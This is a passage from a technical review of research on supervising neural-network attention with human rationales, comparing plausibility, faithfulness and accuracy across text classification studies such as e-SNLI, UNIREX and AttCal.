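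The problem was probably the yes-or-no labels rather than the softmax. In the same networks, Nguyen and colleagues trained the softmax weights directly on machine-made targets that sum to 1, and attention became more plausible on two of the three datasets. Stacey and colleagues rescaled human labels in the same way, and direct supervision worked. The small values of λ may also have contributed, since the best value for BERT was ten times the largest one that Nguyen and colleagues report. (The losses and networks differ, so this comparison is rough.)

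The machine-made targets kept mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives, which account for 73% of the highlighted words in e-SNLI and more than 53% in the other two datasets. For e-SNLI, each word's weight depended on its similarity to the words in the other sentence. For posts and reviews, each word's weight was how often annotators had highlighted it, so this method still needs some human annotation.

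Nguyen and colleagues measured plausibility by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when attention ranks every highlighted word above the rest. Human supervision improved plausibility on all three datasets. On Yelp-Hat, however, the machine-made targets eventually gave better results than human supervision, and the network's score approached the targets' own score of 0.65. On HateXplain, the targets scored only 0.52 and helped little. Whether a word is hateful often depends on its context, which a fixed weight for each word can't capture.

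An entropy penalty on attention also improved plausibility at small weights, but the weight was easy to set too high. At λ = 0.06 on e-SNLI, the task F-score fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. In one example, the network attended only to "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that supervision improves plausibility without reducing accuracy, but they also report that it lowered task performance on e-SNLI. They blame the annotation instructions, under which annotators didn't highlight words that the two sentences share. The instructions can't fully explain the drop, because Stacey and colleagues gained 0.52 points on the same dataset's validation pairs using the highlights alone. The drop more likely comes from the network or the overlap loss.

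With three or five LSTM layers instead of one, attention was less plausible under all three training methods, even though task performance improved. Each layer mixes information from the surrounding words into a word's vector, a process called *contextualisation*. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that deeper layers discard information needed to distinguish words through attention. Vision transformers have a related problem, since a patch's vector can contain information from elsewhere in the image.

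They conclude that plausible attention in deep transformers remains doubtful, and their preliminary tests on BERT-like networks gave them little hope. Stacey and colleagues' results are a reason not to extend this doubt to supervised heads, because the last of BERT's 12 layers learned to pick out highlighted words reasonably well. Each BERT layer adds its output to the vector it received, which may help preserve a word's identity.

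### Rationales as extra labels

Rationales could improve accuracy just by giving the network more information about each text. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) tested this by comparing two uses of the same annotations. In one, the network learned to predict which words were in the rationale as a second task. In the other, the rationale supervised the network's attention through a KL divergence with λ = 0.3.

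The networks read a sentence that mentions two things and classified the relation between them. In the MPQA corpus, the relation is one party's positive, negative or neutral attitude towards something else. In the GoodFor/BadFor corpus (GFBF), it is whether one thing helps or harms another, as in a sentence claiming that socialised medicine will "hurt" Medicare.

| Corpus | No rationales (%) | Rationales as a second task (%) | Rationales supervise attention (%) |
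|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA | 62.4 | 63.0 | 68.7 |
| GFBF | 80.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

The second task alone produced more than half of the gain on GFBF, but only about a tenth on MPQA. Zhong and colleagues tuned the weight of the second task more thoroughly than λ, so the comparison, if anything, favours the second task. Supervising attention can therefore add something beyond the information in the labels, though this is still untested on CUB.

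These gains are much larger than those on e-SNLI, probably because the datasets are small. GFBF had only about 700 labelled relations for training in each fold, compared with about 550,000 sentence pairs in e-SNLI. The Concept Transformer showed a similar pattern on MNIST even/odd, where concept labels helped with a few hundred images but not with 7,000. Just 100 rationales improved the F-score by about 2.5 points on each corpus, in a harder version of the task that included pairs with no relation.

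### Whether supervised attention becomes more faithful

Zhong and colleagues also measured faithfulness. They masked each word in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the network's confidence in its prediction. They then ranked the words by attention and counted how many ranked above that word. They also added up the attention on those words, a sum that would average 0.5 for a random ranking.

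| Corpus and training | Words to check | Attention ranked above the word |
|---|---|---|
| GFBF, no rationales | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| GFBF, 100 rationales | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| GFBF, all rationales | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| MPQA, all rationales | 16.98 | 0.69 |

The GFBF figures are for correct predictions, and the pattern was similar for wrong ones. On this corpus, training on rationales made attention far more faithful. Without that training, attention was worse than random at finding the most influential word.

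On MPQA, supervision made attention more plausible, but the attention was still unfaithful. Crowd workers compared the two networks' maps on sentences that both had classified correctly, and preferred the supervised map in 34.7% of comparisons and the unsupervised one in 18.0%, with no preference in the rest. But the supervised map was worse than random at locating the most influential word. The results section has no comparable measurement for the unsupervised network on MPQA, so it's unclear whether supervision improved or reduced faithfulness.

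Zhong and colleagues suspect that the rationales on MPQA are too long. They average more than four words and include redundant ones, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over", while those on GFBF average fewer than two words. But length alone can't explain a figure of 17. If attention had matched a five-word rationale that contained the most influential word, checking five words would be enough to find it. Either attention often missed the rationale on new sentences, or the network often relied on words outside it.

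*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) compared supervision with a method that doesn't train on individual rationales, using 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The networks read the facts of a case and predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claimed the state had violated. They produced a yes-or-no mask over the paragraphs, rather than attention weights, and classified the case from the selected paragraphs.

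Chalkidis and colleagues supervised one network with *silver* rationales, the paragraphs that the court's own decision refers to. They trained the other with a *singularity* constraint instead, which requires the selected paragraphs to support better predictions than a random selection. Both networks aimed to select about 30% of the paragraphs. They took this figure from the silver rationales, so the second network still relied partly on human labels.

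They used two common measures of faithfulness. *Sufficiency* is how much the probability of the correct labels drops when the network sees only the rationale, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is how much it drops when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. The last two columns of the table show the share of top-ranked paragraphs that agree with the silver rationales and with the rationales a legal expert marked in 50 cases.

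| Training | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Match with silver (%) | Match with expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on length only | 0.063 | 0.181 | 43.1 ± 6.5 | 51.9 ± 5.7 |
| Silver supervision | 0.053 | 0.191 | 43.1 ± 5.0 | 51.4 ± 6.7 |
| Singularity | 0.040 | 0.204 | 45.1 ± 2.1 | 53.6 ± 2.3 |

Singularity has the best score on every measure, but the differences in agreement with people are well within the variation between runs. Silver supervision didn't improve the match with silver rationales, so the network apparently learned little from them. This experiment is therefore weak evidence about how faithful a network would be if it did learn to match human rationales. The silver labels are also noisy. According to the expert, they omit relevant paragraphs and include some that the court cited for technical reasons.

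### Training for plausibility and faithfulness together

If matching human rationales doesn't reliably make an explanation faithful, one can add faithfulness to the loss. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained a classifier together with an *extractor*, which scores each word's importance and selects the highest-scoring ones as the rationale. Their total loss is

$$L=L_{task}+\alpha_c L_{comp}+\alpha_s L_{suff}+\alpha_p L_{plaus},$$

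where the α's are weights. The plausibility loss, L_plaus, trains the extractor to match human rationales. The comprehensiveness loss, L_comp, is low if removing the selected words makes the correct class much less likely. The sufficiency loss, L_suff, is low if the selected words alone are enough to keep it likely.

Gradients can't pass through the step that picks the top words, so the two faithfulness losses train the classifier to depend on the words the extractor selects. In one version, the classifier and extractor share most of their network, so the losses also affect the extractor.

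Across five datasets, the version trained for plausibility but not faithfulness had the best plausibility and task performance among methods that used human rationales. It also had the worst faithfulness. Adding the faithfulness losses raised faithfulness to a moderate level while keeping the other two scores high.

A smaller comparison shows how the source of the rationale matters. Chan and colleagues trained every classifier in the table with the faithfulness losses.

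| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with people (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 44.9 | 94.1 |
| Human rationales | 0.232 | 0.249 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Separate extractor | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Extractor sharing the network | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7 |

Even when the classifier was trained to depend on the exact words people chose, those words were less sufficient than the ones a learned extractor selected. People may leave out words that the network needs. The learned extractors' selections agreed somewhat less with people's choices but were more sufficient, and accuracy barely changed. The differences in comprehensiveness are less certain because the scores varied a lot between runs.

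Chan and colleagues test faithfulness with the same two measures they train on, so a network can score better by becoming good at handling texts with missing words, without its explanations improving in other respects. Their headline advantage of 32.9% over the strongest rival methods also depends on which methods they compared, because it comes from a composite score that places each method between the worst and best in the comparison.

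UNIREX supervises an extractor rather than attention, but its faithfulness losses could be adapted to images. For example, one could train a Concept Transformer on photographs with the most-attended patches removed, and penalise it if it still recognised the bird with confidence.

### Specialised text and large language models

More recent work has tried to fix or replace the targets. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *De-biased Attention Supervision for Text Classification with Causality* that attention supervision can lower accuracy, especially in specialised fields, because of two biases. One comes from how common each label is in the dataset, and the other from words that occur with only one label. For example, a drug name that appears only in records of one disease could attract attention regardless of the rest of the record.

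They correct the first bias with *backdoor adjustment*, a standard causal method that estimates an effect within each group and averages the results. They correct the second by subtracting the word's direct effect on the prediction. These corrections improved both classification accuracy and the coherence of the attention maps on one medical and one legal dataset.

In *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, Liu (2025, revised 2026) uses the pretrained transformer RoBERTa to compare this method with simpler supervision on general text. The simpler targets come from TF-IDF, a formula that gives high weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in others.

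| Training | AG News (%) | IMDB (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention supervision | 91.87 | 86.28 | 90.38 |
| TF-IDF targets | 89.32 | 88.06 | 89.32 |
| De-biased supervision | 91.57 | 88.32 | 90.18 |
| Liu's method | 92.12 | 88.68 | 91.33 |

The TF-IDF targets lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets, and the de-biased method reversed most of that drop. This fits the claim by Wu and colleagues that biased targets cause some of the drop in task performance from attention supervision.

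Liu's own method, AttCal, needs no word-level labels. It deletes words at random, with a higher chance for words that have more attention, and measures how much the deletion changes a summary of the text. It then raises attention to words whose deletion changes the summary a lot. A penalty discourages deletions that greatly increase the task loss. The method updates only the language model's attention matrices.

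Liu applied it to seven language models with 6 to 9 billion parameters and reported higher accuracy for each one on all five datasets. The size of these gains is hard to trust. Liu claims an increase of up to 15.8% for Llama3-8B in the abstract, but the results table shows its SST-2 accuracy rising from 75.2% to 84.0%, which is 8.8 points. Unsupervised RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News is 91.87% in one table and 83.1% in another. Some of the language models also started far below RoBERTa, with Llama2-7B at 57.5% on AG News, so part of the improvement may come from ordinary training on the task.

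On 100 sentences from SST-2, Liu compared the three most-attended words with the three that annotators considered most important. The average overlap (IoU) was 0.43 without supervision, 0.57 with the de-biased method and 0.68 with AttCal. If this result holds up, attention can match human judgements quite closely without being trained on them. Such a match is more likely in sentiment classification, where a few strong words often decide the answer for both people and networks, than for concepts such as "black wing", which a network may not need to separate from the rest of the bird.
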